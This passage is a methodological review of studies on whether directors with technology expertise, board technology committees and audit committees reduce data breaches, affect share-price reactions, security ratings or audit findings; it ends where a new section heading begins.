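If both effects are real, a company that follows the usual advice to recruit technology experts by appointing another company's CIO to its board reduces its own risk of a breach but raises the other company's, because the CIO is distracted. The total number of breaches falls only if the first effect is larger than the second. Appointing retired CIOs would avoid the distraction, but their knowledge goes out of date.

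*The impact of CIO characteristics on data breaches* offers contrary evidence on the home company. According to a summary by the security firm Istari, the study found that companies whose CIOs sit on outside boards are less likely to have a breach. But better CIOs may get more board invitations. A comparison between companies would then make outside seats look protective, even if taking a seat makes a given company less safe.

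### Directors with computing degrees

*Corporate Cybersecurity Governance* is the most detailed study of directors' technical education and breaches. It covers 3,811 US listed companies from 2010 to 2021, with 22,106 firm-years and 428 incidents from the Audit Analytics database. The researchers searched directors' recorded qualifications for terms such as "computer" and "information technology" and for a long list of certificates. The key variable is the share of directors on the board with at least one match.

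This definition ignores work experience, so a career CISO with a history degree counts only if the database also records a security certificate. The list of certificates includes demanding security qualifications, but also Microsoft Office User Specialist and a master's degree in library science. On average, directors who qualify hold only 0.1 percent of board seats. By contrast, *Inexpert Supervision* found that nearly 15 percent of sampled companies disclosed a director with cybersecurity expertise. The comparison group of boards without an IT-educated director must therefore include many that have real technology experts.

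Companies with a larger share of IT-educated directors on their boards had significantly fewer incidents of phishing (tricking an employee), misconfiguration (leaving a system's security settings wrong) and unauthorised access (for instance, with stolen passwords). The study found no significant effect on malware, attacks whose method the company did not disclose, or the total number of breaches.

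The researchers explain this by arguing that IT-educated directors improve staff habits and awareness more than technical defences. Better habits and awareness help against phishing and weak passwords, while malware calls for technical defences. As evidence, they show that companies with such directors use more cybersecurity terms in their annual reports but have no higher overheads, which the study uses in place of IT spending. But annual reports reflect what lawyers think a company should disclose as well as how its employees behave, and overheads also include advertising and executive pay.

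In the study, IT-educated directors are also associated with fewer lost records. However, the regression includes every firm-year and counts zero lost records where there was no breach, so the association could come from fewer breaches rather than less severe ones. The result therefore does not establish that IT-educated directors limit the damage once an attacker gets in. The estimated total cost of breaches is higher with IT-educated directors, but the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.23).

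### Less than one expected incident

The study's published averages can be used to estimate how many incidents to expect at companies with an IT-educated director, which the researchers did not calculate. If such directors held 0.1 percent of seats and the average board had 8.5 directors, about 190 firm-years would include one. The 0.1 percent is heavily rounded, though. The study's breakdown by industry gives a more precise average of 0.005 IT-educated directors per board, or about 110 firm-years out of 22,106.

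The next table shows the number of incidents expected in 110 firm-years at the sample's average rates. The last column shows the predicted effect of having one IT-educated director on a board of average size, calculated from the coefficient in the model without control variables.

| Type of incident | Average rate | Expected in 110 firm-years | Chance of none | Predicted effect of one director |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
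| Phishing | 0.3% | 0.33 | 72% | −0.33 points |
| Misconfiguration | 0.2% | 0.22 | 80% | −0.22 points |
| Unauthorised access | 0.4% | 0.44 | 64% | −0.43 points |
| Malware | 0.5% | 0.55 | 58% | +0.18 points |
| Undisclosed method | 0.6% | 0.66 | 52% | +0.79 points |

In the first three rows, the predicted effect of one director is as large as the average rate, which is the result a regression produces when the group has no incidents of that type. The group almost certainly had none, because a single phishing incident in 110 firm-years would be a rate of 0.9 percent, three times the average, and would have made the association positive. Even in 190 firm-years, one incident would put the rate above average.

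The main finding appears to be that about 110 firm-years with IT-educated directors contained no phishing, misconfiguration or unauthorised access, when one incident in total was expected. If these directors made no difference, a sample of that size would still have no incidents more than a third of the time. A sample of 190 firm-years would have none about 18 percent of the time.

How can such a weak pattern have a p-value of 0.011, as the phishing result does in the model with controls? An ordinary standard error for a regression coefficient is roughly the standard deviation of the outcome, divided by the standard deviation of the predictor times the square root of the number of observations. With the study's figures for phishing:

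0.061 / (0.010 × √22,106) = 0.041

The phishing coefficient is −0.018, less than half a standard error from zero, and its p-value by the ordinary formula would be about 0.66. The published p-value implies a standard error of only 0.007. The difference probably comes from a "robust" formula, which estimates uncertainty from the scatter of the data. If every firm-year with an IT-educated director has zero phishing incidents, that group has almost no scatter, and the robust formula gives a small standard error even though there is little data. The group probably did have a malware incident, and the published malware result implies a standard error of 0.040, not far from the 0.049 that the ordinary formula gives.

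The total number of breaches fits this reading too. The three negative coefficients add up to −0.083 and the two positive ones to +0.082, so the effect on total breaches is −0.001. Companies with an IT-educated director apparently had about as many breaches as others, roughly two in all, and those breaches happened to be of the other types. Nearly half of all incidents in the sample belong to the three types with negative coefficients, so two breaches would both be of other types around 30 percent of the time. The same pattern could also arise if a company had a phishing attack and didn't disclose the method.

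The researchers call the effects economically significant. For example, an increase of one standard deviation in the share of IT-educated directors goes with 6 percent fewer phishing incidents. That increase is only about a twelfth of a director, so the same estimates scaled up to one whole director imply around 70 percent fewer phishing incidents and nearly 90 percent fewer cases of unauthorised access. Effects that large are not believable for one board member's degree.

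The study's robustness checks cannot solve this problem because they all use the same small group with the same missing incidents. The researchers measured directors' education up to three years earlier, compared companies with their industry averages, changed the type of regression and randomly dropped a quarter of the observations without an IT-educated director. The results are not evidence that IT-educated directors are useless, because a group this small could not reveal even a large benefit.

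### The disclosure-law instrument

Companies choose their directors, so the researchers also used Heckman's method, the two-step correction that Haislip and colleagues applied to technology committees. Their instrument combines whether a company's headquarters state has passed a data breach disclosure law with the number of IT-educated directors on the boards of companies in that state. They reason that such a law makes boards more aware of cybersecurity, and that companies then appoint an expert if there are some nearby.

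The instrument is valid only if it affects recorded breaches through the board alone. But disclosure laws are meant to make companies reveal breaches, and the study counts only disclosed breaches, so a new law can raise the count even if security and the board stay the same. The researchers defend the instrument by arguing that nobody can predict when a state will pass its law. Unpredictable timing makes it less likely that companies prepared for the law, but the law still changes what they report.

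This flaw would probably make IT-educated directors look worse, since more of them would appear where more breaches come to light. It therefore does not explain the favourable results, but it undermines the claim that the correction has dealt with selection. The number of local experts would instead make these directors look better, since states with more experts probably also have more security engineers to hire. The count also appears to include the company's own directors, which would mean that the instrument is partly measuring the very thing it is used to predict.

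The breach-notification laws also offer little variation to exploit. California's law, the first in the country, took effect in 2003, and all but a few states had one by 2010, when the sample begins. The laws also generally protect a state's residents wherever the company is based. A retailer based in Alabama, one of the last states to act, already had to notify its customers in California. For a company that sells nationwide, a new law in its home state would change little about its reporting, but it would also give the company little reason to look for a new director.

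Correcting for selection hardly changes the coefficients for the three types of attack, which is unsurprising because the correction cannot add incidents to a group that has none.

### Appointments after a breach

The study also found that breaches were followed by an increase in IT-educated directors, which was statistically significant over two and three years. Over one year the p-value is 0.062, although the paper's text puts it below 0.05. Malware attacks and attacks by an undisclosed method were most clearly associated with later appointments, while phishing had no association.

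The increase in IT-educated directors after a breach is tiny. The coefficient over two or three years is 0.001, and the study defines the outcome as a number of directors, so companies added about one such director for every thousand breaches. The sample has 428 breaches. If the coefficient is instead a share of the board, companies made roughly one appointment per 120 breaches, or about four in the whole sample. Companies may well have responded to breaches by recruiting people with careers in technology, but a search of degrees and certificates would miss most of them.

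The researchers then report that companies had fewer breaches after adding IT-educated directors, and they describe the two findings as a feedback loop in which companies learn from attacks. The second finding depends on an even smaller group, because companies that recently added such a director are a subset of those that have one. The types of attack with significant associations also differ from those in the first finding. Recent appointments are associated with less malware, even within a year, but have no significant association with misconfiguration, and the association with phishing appears only over three years. If these directors reduced breaches mainly by improving staff habits, phishing and misconfiguration should have fallen first.

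Appointments this rare can't have distorted the study's other results much, so reverse causation is a minor concern here. It is a more serious concern in data that treat directors' past work as expertise. Frank, who counted work in technology, cybersecurity and consulting, found mostly positive associations between board expertise and breaches, and attributes them to companies strengthening their boards after an incident.

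## Share prices and board changes after an IT failure

*Corporate Cybersecurity Governance* found that companies add IT-educated directors after a breach. In *Operational IT Failures, IT Value Destruction, and Board-Level IT Governance Changes* (2017), Michel Benaroch and Anna Chernobai followed the boards of listed US financial companies after 110 operational IT failures. These are events that compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data or systems, including outages and processing errors as well as attacks. The companies' share prices fell on the news, and the companies then increased the IT competence of their boards. The increase was larger at companies whose shares had fallen further.

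### Who joins and who leaves

Supporters of technology-expert directors usually want independent outsiders, and these companies did not add them. *Week 6*, Joe's summary of the paper on a Temple University course site, lists the four changes that Benaroch and Chernobai looked for: more independent directors with IT experience, more executive directors with IT experience (managers who also sit on the board), turnover among CIOs with board seats, and new board IT committees. They found changes only among executives. Executive directors with IT experience became more common, and CIOs left the board more often, though less so at companies that relied heavily on IT.

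Benaroch and Chernobai count the departure of a CIO as an improvement in governance. That is reasonable if the CIO was to blame and someone better took over, but a board that loses its CIO and doesn't appoint another ends up with less technical knowledge. The link with the share price also doesn't prove that directors were responding to investors. A serious failure alarms both groups, so the price fall may simply reflect how serious the failure was.

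The two researchers see the appointments partly as a message to investors. In a press release on Newswise, Benaroch argues that companies which make significant board changes "tend to bounce back more quickly" because they show commitment to preventing a repeat. If so, an appointment can benefit shareholders without making any system safer. Companies with the money and confidence to recruit well might also have recovered faster without the appointments.

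Boards may also revise committee duties after an IT failure. Lankton, Price and Karim studied audit committee charters and linked IT oversight duties to the combination of a breach and an existing technology committee. They suggest that a board that already oversees technology is inclined to add more oversight once a breach has exposed a weakness. The American Accounting Association adds that companies with these features do not all take the same approach. Charters are also easy to amend, and new wording does not show that the committee spends more time on IT.

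*What is the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms?* (Kamiya, Kang and colleagues, 2018) reports similar reactions across industries. Companies that suffered a cyberattack became more likely to increase board oversight of risk. They also made bonuses a smaller share of the chief executive's pay and replaced some stock options with restricted stock, which gives a chief executive less reason to take risks.

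### How far share prices fall

Kamiya and colleagues found an average abnormal return of −0.76 percent over three days for 113 attacks announced between 2005 and 2014. The average company in the sample was worth almost $58 billion, so the average loss in market value was $439 million per attack. When attackers took financial information, such as card or Social Security numbers, the average abnormal return was −1.12 percent. After other attacks, shares did slightly better than expected.

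Outages and malfunctions can also lower share prices. *An Event Study Analysis of the Economic Impact of IT Operational Risk* (Goldstein, Chernobai and Benaroch, 2011) examined 142 IT failures at US financial companies between 1985 and 2009. In 75 of them, a system stopped working or worked wrongly, for example because of a software bug, and shares fell by an average of 1.18 percent over three days. In the other 67, someone stole, misused, exposed or destroyed data, and the average return was close to zero. Goldstein and colleagues argue that malfunctions reveal deeper weaknesses, which are harder to repair than a gap in data protection. Another possible explanation is that the malfunctions were bigger. Among the 59 failures with a known loss, the average was $28 million for malfunctions and $4.6 million for data incidents, although the difference was not statistically significant.

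The 2023 SEC rule that dropped a proposed requirement to disclose directors' cybersecurity expertise also made companies report material cyber incidents promptly, which gives researchers a more uniform set of announcements. *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incident Disclosures* (2025) covers 54 of these reports. Share prices fell by an average of 3.07 percent over a seven-day window. This is a larger drop than in the older studies, probably in part because companies have to file only when they consider an incident material.

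The standard deviation of those returns was 9.36 percentage points, so a typical company's return was far from the average. If a study compared two types of board, with 107 failures split evenly between them and the same standard deviation, the true difference would have to be about 5 points for the study to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Returns vary less over a shorter window, but even with half the standard deviation, the difference would have to be 2.5 points, more than three times the average fall that Kamiya and colleagues found.

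### Softer falls and harder falls

Event studies disagree about whether board oversight protects the share price.

| Study | Events | Board feature | Price fall where the board has it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Higgs and colleagues | Breaches with an outside source, 2005–2014 | Technology committee | Smaller |
| Kamiya and colleagues | 113 cyberattacks, 2005–2014 | Board or committee explicitly monitors risk | Smaller, by about 6 points |
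| Benaroch and Fink | 107 operational IT failures | IT-competent directors | Larger |

Higgs and colleagues linked technology committees to more reported breaches, but also found that share prices fell less after a breach at companies with such a committee. They take the smaller fall as a sign that investors value the committee.

In *No Rose without a thorn*, Benaroch and Fink (2021) predicted and found that share prices fall further after an IT failure when the board has more IT competence. They argue that investors expect an IT-competent board to oversee technology well, and so pay more for the shares. A failure suggests that the board was less effective than they thought, so they withdraw this premium as well as marking the company down for the failure itself. The result held after the study corrected for the fact that companies choose how much IT competence to have on the board.

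Suppose that shares in a company with an IT-competent board trade at $103 and shares in an otherwise identical company trade at $100. Both companies have the same outage, investors decide that the two boards are equally ineffective, and both share prices drop to $98. The first company's shares have fallen 4.9 percent and the second's 2 percent. The larger fall does not mean that the competent board did any damage. The extra $3 loss is the premium that investors had placed on its expertise before the outage.

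However, high expectations do not always lead to a larger fall. Suppose that a company has a 2 percent chance of a failure each year if its oversight is good and a 10 percent chance if it is poor, and that poor oversight makes it worth about 5 percent less. If investors initially give a probability *p* that oversight is good, Bayes' rule gives their belief after a failure:

*p* after failure = 0.02*p* / (0.02*p* + 0.10(1 − *p*))

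| Belief in good oversight before | Belief after a failure | Price fall from the change in belief |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 8% | 1.1% |
| 70% | 32% | 1.9% |
| 95% | 79% | 0.8% |

An IT failure disappoints investors most when they were fairly confident in the board's oversight. Investors who were almost certain that oversight was good blame bad luck and hardly change their minds, while those who expected little had little confidence to lose. A technology expert on the board therefore makes the share price fall further if the expert had raised investors' confidence from 30 to 70 percent, but less if the expert had raised it from 70 to 95 percent.

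This would reconcile the opposite results, but almost any price reaction could then fit the theory. A proper test would measure expectations before the failure, for instance by checking whether the share price rose on the day the company announced the expert's appointment. If it did not, there was probably no premium to lose.

Benaroch (2024), in *Cyber Failures and IT Capability Reputation*, tests a related idea on 264 failures. Companies lost market value and reputation for IT capability in proportion to the severity of the weakness that the failure revealed. This is good evidence that investors use failures to revise their opinion of a company. It is weaker evidence that disappointed expectations explain the loss, because companies without a strong IT reputation lost value too. Benaroch notes that the result still has to be reconciled with studies in which a good corporate reputation reduces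 the loss.

### Event type, sample and measure

The most promising way to reconcile the results is to separate the events by type. The softer reaction that Higgs and colleagues found applies to breaches from outside the firm, which investors can blame on a criminal. Operational IT failures also include outages and processing errors, which Goldstein and colleagues describe as mostly accidental and internal. An IT-competent board has no obvious excuse for those. Researchers could test this explanation by splitting the 107 failures in *No Rose without a thorn* by cause. If it is right, IT competence should make the reaction harsher after a botched software update but not after a hack.

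The difference may also come from the samples. The two favourable results probably rest on many of the same breaches, because Higgs and colleagues and Kamiya and colleagues both used the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse list for 2005 to 2014. Companies with technology committees are also rare in such data. Haislip and colleagues' largely overlapping sample included only five breaches at companies with a committee, and a smaller average price fall after so few breaches could easily be due to chance.

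The 6-point difference in Kamiya and colleagues' study is too large to take literally, because the attacked companies' shares fell by less than 1 percent on average. If a tenth of those companies lacked explicit risk oversight, a 6-point gap would mean that their shares fell by about 6.2 percent on average and the other companies' shares by only 0.2 percent. Since 2010 the SEC has required listed companies to describe the board's role in overseeing risk, so companies that mentioned none must have become rare. A few very bad cases may account for most of the estimate.

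The studies also measure different things. Kamiya and colleagues' measure doesn't involve technology, since an audit committee of accountants qualifies if it monitors risk. A technology committee is closer to the subject, but most of the charters that Harrast and Swaney read did not mention operational IT risk, so investors who are reassured by such a committee may misunderstand its job. Benaroch and Fink measured the competence of the directors themselves. Perhaps investors expect formal oversight to ensure a good response to failures and expect competent directors to prevent them, so a failure disappoints investors only when they had thought the directors competent. That would fit all three results, but none of the researchers asked investors what they had expected.

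### Failures that never reach the share price

An event study can include only failures that happened, so it leaves out those that were prevented. Suppose 1,000 companies without an expert have 20 minor failures in a year, which each lower the share price by 1 percent, and 10 major ones, which each lower it by 4 percent. The average fall is 2 percent. Another 1,000 companies would have had the same failures, but their experts prevent 15 of the minor ones. That leaves 5 minor and 10 major failures, with an average fall of 3 percent. An event study would show a larger average fall at the companies with experts, even though the experts halved the number of failures and made none of them worse.

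Attacks that companies disclosed themselves had little effect on share prices in Amir and colleagues' study, while attacks that others uncovered had a large one. Bai found that companies whose audit committees are responsible for cyber risk disclose more fully and faster. If technology committees have a similar effect, more of the breaches their companies disclose will be minor ones that other companies would have kept quiet, and more of the news will come from the company itself. The average price fall would then be smaller even if the committee had prevented nothing and investors had never heard of it.

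How far a share price falls after an IT failure doesn't show how often failures happen. To test whether expert directors prevent failures, researchers have to measure that frequency and account for companies that appointed their experts because of a failure.

### How failures produce experts in the data

Benaroch and Chernobai's results show most of the steps by which reverse causation could occur. A company has an IT failure, its share price falls, and the board responds by adding directors with IT experience, who usually stay for years. A researcher who later counts breaches and experts finds both at the same companies, and may conclude that experts don't help or even do harm.

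In an invented example, 100 companies hold data that hackers want and have a 10 percent chance of a breach each year. Another 900 have a 1 percent chance. None of the 1,000 has an expert at the start, but each appoints one at the beginning of the year after its first breach, and the expert stays. The experts have no effect at all on security. Over ten years, the expected counts are:

| | Firm-years | Breaches | Breach rate |
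| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With an expert | 743 | 39 | 5.2% |
| Without an expert | 9,257 | 151 | 1.6% |

The breach rate is more than three times as high with an expert as without one, even though the experts are useless and each arrived after the breach that prompted the appointment. This is because companies at higher risk are more likely to have a first breach and therefore to appoint an expert. The 100 attractive targets account for 47 percent of the firm-years with an expert, but only 7 percent of those without. Annual data would widen the gap further, because they can count the breach that prompted an appointment as one that happened under the expert.

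Frank found a similar pattern in a doctoral dissertation at Drexel University, using 70,606 firm-years from 2004 to 2021 and 1,080 breaches. It looks at technology committees, cybersecurity committees, and directors with backgrounds in technology, cybersecurity, consulting or the Big Four accounting firms. In ordinary regressions, most of these were associated with more breaches, which Frank attributes to reverse causation. Company size may also contribute, since big companies attract hackers and can recruit partners from big accounting firms.

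With fixed effects, Frank found significantly fewer breaches at companies with a cybersecurity committee. An ordinary regression can show the opposite because it mostly compares companies with and without a committee, and those with one are more often attractive targets. Fixed effects remove that lasting difference between companies.

Reverse causation also distorts fixed-effects results, but in the opposite direction. Suppose one of the attractive targets in the example has its first breach in year five. Before the appointment, it has had one breach in five years, a rate of 20 percent. Afterwards the rate returns to its normal 10 percent, so the expert seems to have halved the risk. This happens because the period before an appointment always ends with the breach that prompted it. For all 1,000 companies together, a fixed-effects model would estimate that these experts, who in fact have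 no effect, reduce the yearly chance of a breach by about 25 percentage points.

Real boards are less mechanical, so the distortion in real data should be much smaller. Even so, if companies formed cybersecurity committees after breaches and the committees did nothing, a researcher would expect a positive association in the ordinary regression and a negative one with fixed effects. The same pattern would appear if the committees worked. Frank advises boards to set up oversight before a breach rather than after, which may be sensible, but the change of sign cannot show that doing so prevents breaches.

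Frank tested six measures. If they were unrelated, at least one would come out significant by chance about a quarter of the time at the usual 5 percent threshold.

Fixed effects also cannot separate the effect of a new director or committee from that of new spending. After its 2013 breach, for example, Target announced security measures that cost $100 million, according to Kamiya and colleagues. Better detection after a board change could also hide a real fall in breaches.

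Researchers could remove part of the distortion by comparing two breached companies in the same industry whose shares fell by the same amount after a similar breach, one of which added an expert while the other did not. They would count breaches from the following year onwards. Matching on the price fall matters because Benaroch and Chernobai found that board changes depend on it. The two boards would still have had reasons for choosing differently, which may affect later breaches.

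### Appointments that a company's own breach did not prompt

A better comparison would use directors who joined for reasons unrelated to their company's own security. Klein, Manini and Shi (2021), in *Across the Pond*, came close to this by studying more than 2,000 US companies in the years around the European Union's 2016 adoption of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that applies to US companies with users in Europe. The share of boards that discussed cyber risk in their proxy statements rose from 11 to 23 percent, and the share that explicitly assigned it to the board or a committee rose from 9 to 17 percent. After the law was adopted, almost a quarter of boards had a director with cyber or IT expertise. Healthcare companies, which already had to follow US rules on patient data, changed less.

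Klein and colleagues found that the more a board had changed between 2014 and 2016, the less likely its company was to suffer an attack or breach between 2017 and 2019. This is some of the more encouraging evidence for board oversight, because companies did not have to suffer a breach before their boards changed. But the law did not force any company to appoint an expert, so each board decided how much to change. Boards that act promptly on a new law may run companies that also install security updates promptly. Companies with more European business did not respond more strongly, which suggests that many boards were reacting to a general sense of alarm rather than to the law itself. The result also reflects greater attention, new directors and new committee duties together, so it can't show how much the new directors contributed.

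*Widely publicized events and the demand for director skills* reports that other companies became more likely to appoint an IT-skilled director after the Target breach, but not after the Equifax breach. The reason appears to be a shortage of candidates. The IT-skilled directors whom companies did appoint after the Equifax breach had less experience but higher pay.

A rule that forced companies to appoint experts would give clearer evidence of whether those experts reduce breaches. The SEC's 2022 proposal would not have been enough, because it would have required only disclosure. A regulator could, for example, require every listed company with revenue above $1 billion to have a director who has worked in security for at least five years. Researchers could then compare companies just above and just below the threshold, before and after the deadline. The two groups should be similar in size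 and in their appeal to hackers, so if breaches fell only in the group above the threshold, the new directors would be the likely cause.

At Frank's breach rate of 1.5 percent a year, researchers would need about 14,500 firm-years in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a one-quarter fall in the rate. That would take almost 1,500 companies on each side of the threshold for ten years, and many of them would be far from the threshold. If candidates are as scarce as they were after Equifax, many companies would also comply by appointing weak candidates. The study would then test the rule fairly but underestimate the effect a good expert can have.

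The unexpected death of a director is another event unrelated to security, so researchers could compare companies that suddenly lost a technology expert with companies that lost a director of another kind. Again, there would be too few cases. WSJ Pro counted 86 S&P 500 directors with recent work in cybersecurity, and if 1 percent of them die in a year, that is fewer than one case a year. If researchers followed each company for three years, at a breach rate of 1.5 percent, they would wait about 25 years for a single breach. They could get an answer sooner from share prices, because every death produces a price reaction. If shares fell further on the death of a technology expert than on the death of another director, investors must have been paying the kind of premium that Benaroch and Fink's argument requires.

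Retirement rules would provide more cases than directors' deaths would. Some boards make directors leave at a fixed age, such as 72 or 75, so the date doesn't depend on the state of the company's security. But the board knows the date years ahead and can recruit another expert in time, so the companies that lose their expertise this way are those that decided they could do without it.

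## Detection time, outside security ratings and audit findings

Few breaches have been recorded at companies with an expert director or a technology committee, but there is more data on other outcomes. Every breached company took some number of days to notice the breach, rating firms score the security of thousands of companies, and auditors examine every listed company's accounts each year. Researchers have compared detection times, security ratings and audit findings with the make-up of boards.

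### From detection to recovery

In a hypothetical case, an intruder enters a retailer's network on 1 March. The security team notices on 1 August (detection), shuts the intruder out on 20 August (containment), tells customers and investors on 10 September (disclosure) and finishes rebuilding the damaged systems in November (recovery). The US standards agency NIST (2025) recommends planning for all of this as part of ordinary risk management. *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment using InsurTech Empowered Risk Factors* (2025) cites an IBM survey in which detection took more than 200 days on average, longer than this retailer's five months.

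Detection and disclosure are the only stages for which there is much evidence about boards. *When to Invest in Security?* (2017) found too few containment times in a public incident database to draw conclusions, and those times combined the delay before detection with the response afterwards. *Corporate Cybersecurity Governance* argues that IT-educated directors speed up detection and containment, but it tests only records lost and costs, although its database includes how long incidents lasted. Nobody seems to have compared recovery times, where a director who insists on tested backups might make the most visible difference.

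The evidence on how quickly companies disclose breaches conflicts. Bai found that breached companies disclosed sooner if their audit committee oversaw cyber risk. Gao (2022), in *Biding Their Time*, studied boards with social ties to other breached companies. Companies that paid IT executives more notified the SEC sooner, and companies that paid other executives more notified it later, but in both cases the board's ties pushed towards delay. Directors who have watched another company go through a breach may want to be sure of the facts first, or may know how much the announcement will harm the company.

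Boards have more direct influence at this stage than at any other. Under the SEC's 2023 rule, a company must report an incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, rather than of discovering it. The law firm Hunton explains in *SEC Finalizes Cybersecurity Disclosure Requirements* that the company must make that decision "without unreasonable delay", and that slow scheduling at board level is one example of such delay.

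### Technology committees and faster detection

Xu, Liu and Li (2023), in *Identifying Data Breaches Timely*, studied listed companies that suffered a data breach between 2010 and 2021. Companies with a board technology committee identified the breach sooner than those without one. The abstract of this short conference paper does not give the difference in days, and they do not appear to have published a fuller version. They call the results preliminary and leave to future work the problem that companies choose whether to have a committee.

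The sample probably includes few companies with a committee. The Audit Analytics database contains 1,374 incidents that listed companies disclosed in the same years. If about 4 percent of them happened at companies with a committee, as in Haislip and colleagues' data, there would be 54, and fewer without the breaches that have no known start date. Detection times also vary widely, and a single intrusion hidden for four years would add 27 days to the average for 54 breaches.

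Reporting time also depends on the kind of breach. Jia, Pan and Shan analysed 19,255 incidents in *Timing and Scale of U.S. Data Breaches* and found that companies took about 79 days longer to report breaches by insiders than breaches by outsiders. Higgs and colleagues found that the extra breaches at companies with technology committees came mainly from outside. If the same is true in the newer data, companies with a committee would look faster simply because they had more of the breaches that come to light quickly. Ransomware comes to light especially quickly because the attacker announces the breach by demanding money.

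Committees also became more common during the period, so breaches at companies with one probably happened later on average. A breach that began in 2010 could stay hidden for a decade and still be in the sample, while one that began in 2020 had to be discovered within a few years to be included. Later breaches therefore seem to have shorter detection times. Comparing only breaches that began in the same year would remove most of this distortion.

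However, another bias makes companies with a committee look worse, because average detection time leaves out breaches that are never found. Suppose ten intruders get into companies without a committee. The companies find six of them after 100 days each and never find the other four, so the recorded average is 100 days. Companies with a committee have ten identical intrusions. They find the same six after 50 days each and the other four after 400 days each, for an average of 190 days. They did better in every case, but their average is almost twice as long. Although average detection time does not depend on how many breaches a company has, it still depends on which ones the company finds.

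The dates companies report may also be unreliable. HKU Business School's *Timely Cybersecurity Disclosure and Information Manipulation* describes research on whether companies manipulate information about incidents to delay disclosure. A company whose legal deadline runs from the day of discovery has a reason to record a later discovery date, which makes its detection look slower and its disclosure faster. If technology committees discourage this, their companies will appear to detect breaches sooner even if their monitoring is no better.

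### Security ratings for 4,149 companies

Companies can be given a security rating whether or not they have been attacked, so ratings avoid the problem of hidden breaches. Diligent Institute's *Cybersecurity, audit, and the board* (2024), a joint report with the rating company Bitsight, covers 4,149 companies in the share indices of seven countries. Bitsight's ratings run from 250 to 900 in steps of ten. The report defines an expert much as NightDragon and Diligent define their top tier, but also includes chief technology officers of cybersecurity companies. About 5 percent of the companies had such an expert.

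| Board | Companies | Average rating | Rated 740 or higher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Specialised committee for cyber, risk or safety | 1,065 | 710 | 45% |
| Audit committee only | 2,888 | 710 | 41% |
| Neither | 196 | 650 | 16% |

Bitsight rates companies from outside, using what anyone could observe over the internet. It can see that a company's web server runs outdated software, that its computers are sending spam or communicating with a criminal's control server, or that its email settings would let a stranger forge its address. It also estimates how quickly the company fixes known flaws. It cannot see whether the backups work, whether an intruder who gets in can move freely between systems, or whether the help desk would give a new password to a convincing impostor who calls. Diligent Institute cites independent studies that link the ratings to actual incidents, so they measure something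 relevant. But some of the items are easy to fix, so a company whose board watches the rating may raise it without improving security much.

The averages do not control for anything, and the gap between 710 and 650 is almost entirely a gap between Japan and the other six countries. The report's appendix, which breaks the results down by index, shows only 27 companies with neither committee in those six countries' indices. Those 27 averaged about 720, slightly better than companies with committees. The rest of the companies with neither committee, almost nine in ten, must come from Japan's Nikkei 225, which has no table of its own. Many Japanese companies have a separate body of statutory auditors instead of an audit committee, so they would be counted as having neither committee regardless of how they oversee cyber risk.

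Little difference remains between the two kinds of committee within a single index. In the S&P 500, companies with a specialised committee average a rating of 690, against 670 for those with only an audit committee, while in London's FTSE 100 both groups average 650. Ratings vary more by industry, with healthcare companies averaging 730 and communications companies 630. Diligent Institute also did not check which committee handled cybersecurity. It assumed that any specialised committee did, which would include a mining company's safety committee, and that the audit committee did at companies without one.

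### The two companies behind the 580

Diligent Institute found no significant correlation between having a cyber expert on the board and a company's security rating. Companies whose expert sat on the audit or specialised committee had an average rating of 700, compared with 580 for those whose expert sat on neither. On that basis, it advises companies to put their expert on one of those committees.

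The second figure comes from two companies. According to the report, two companies had an expert but no audit or specialised committee, and their counterparts' ratings were 21 percent higher, which is the difference between 580 and 700. The experts at these two companies had no committee to join. The sample included roughly 200 companies with experts, and it is hard to believe that all but two had placed the expert on one of those committees. The 700 group probably contains every company that had both an expert and a committee, whether or not the expert sat on it. Its rating of 700 is also lower than the 710 average for all companies with committees.

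Two articles overstate the comparison. Murphy (2024), in a column for Diligent, gives 580 as the average rating for companies without a cyber expert on either committee, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Only 5% of Boards Have Cybersecurity Expertise, Despite Financial Benefits* repeats the figure. That average is hard to reconcile with the rest of the data, because the group would include the 95 percent of companies with no expert, and only 12 percent of the whole sample had a rating below 640.

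The lack of a correlation is informative because the sample is large enough to detect a fairly small difference. Judging by how many companies fall into each band, the ratings have a standard deviation of about 70 points. A comparison of 200 companies with almost 4,000 others would then have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of about 14 points, or a fifth of a standard deviation. None of the breach studies can detect an effect that small. Company size may hide some benefit, because bigger companies have more systems exposed to the internet and lower ratings, and are also more likely to have expert directors (12 percent of S&P 500 companies have them, compared with 7 percent of the broader Russell 3000). Still, if expert directors greatly improved what Bitsight measures, the ratings should have shown some sign of it.

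Bitsight sells the ratings, and Diligent's business with boards may explain why the advice concentrates on committees. Diligent's *Strengthen security, boost company performance with effective board oversight* promotes the report and cites it when crediting boards that set up audit or risk committees with a material difference in shareholder returns. But the report doesn't support that claim, because it compares returns only between companies with high and low security ratings, not between companies with different committees.

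### Audit committees with IT expertise

The best-designed of these studies is about accounting. Ashraf, Michas and Russomanno (2020), in *The Impact of Audit Committee Information Technology Expertise*, found that companies with someone from an IT background on the audit committee were less likely to restate their accounts because of a material error, and announced their earnings sooner. They were also less likely to report an IT-related material weakness, which is a flaw in the controls serious enough to let a significant error into the accounts, such as a system in which any employee can change ledger entries. IT-related flaws made up 55 percent of all the material weaknesses that companies reported. The abstract gives the direction of these differences but not their size.

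A company with good IT may attract both an IT-expert director and a clean audit report, and Ashraf and colleagues tried several ways to rule this out:

- They controlled for the company's other IT attributes, and repeated the analysis on companies that all had high-quality IT.
- They used entropy balancing, which gives more weight to those companies without an expert that resemble the companies with one, until the two groups match on average.
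- They added fixed effects and a difference-in-differences analysis, which compares the change at one group of companies with the change at another over the same period.
- They ran a falsification test, which looks for an effect where there should be none.

Ashraf and colleagues say that the last two sets of tests "largely support" their conclusion, which suggests that not every result held up. A company could still appoint an expert while replacing its accounting system, and the new system would then explain some of the improvement. But the study makes a more thorough attempt to isolate the effect of expertise than the breach studies do.

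These outcomes are also harder to attribute to changes in detection or reporting. A director who is good at finding problems should raise the number of reported weaknesses, just as better detection raises the number of reported breaches, but reported weaknesses fell. An expert might persuade the auditor that a flaw is not serious enough to count as material, but that would not explain the earlier earnings announcements, whose dates are public.

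### Reporting controls and security

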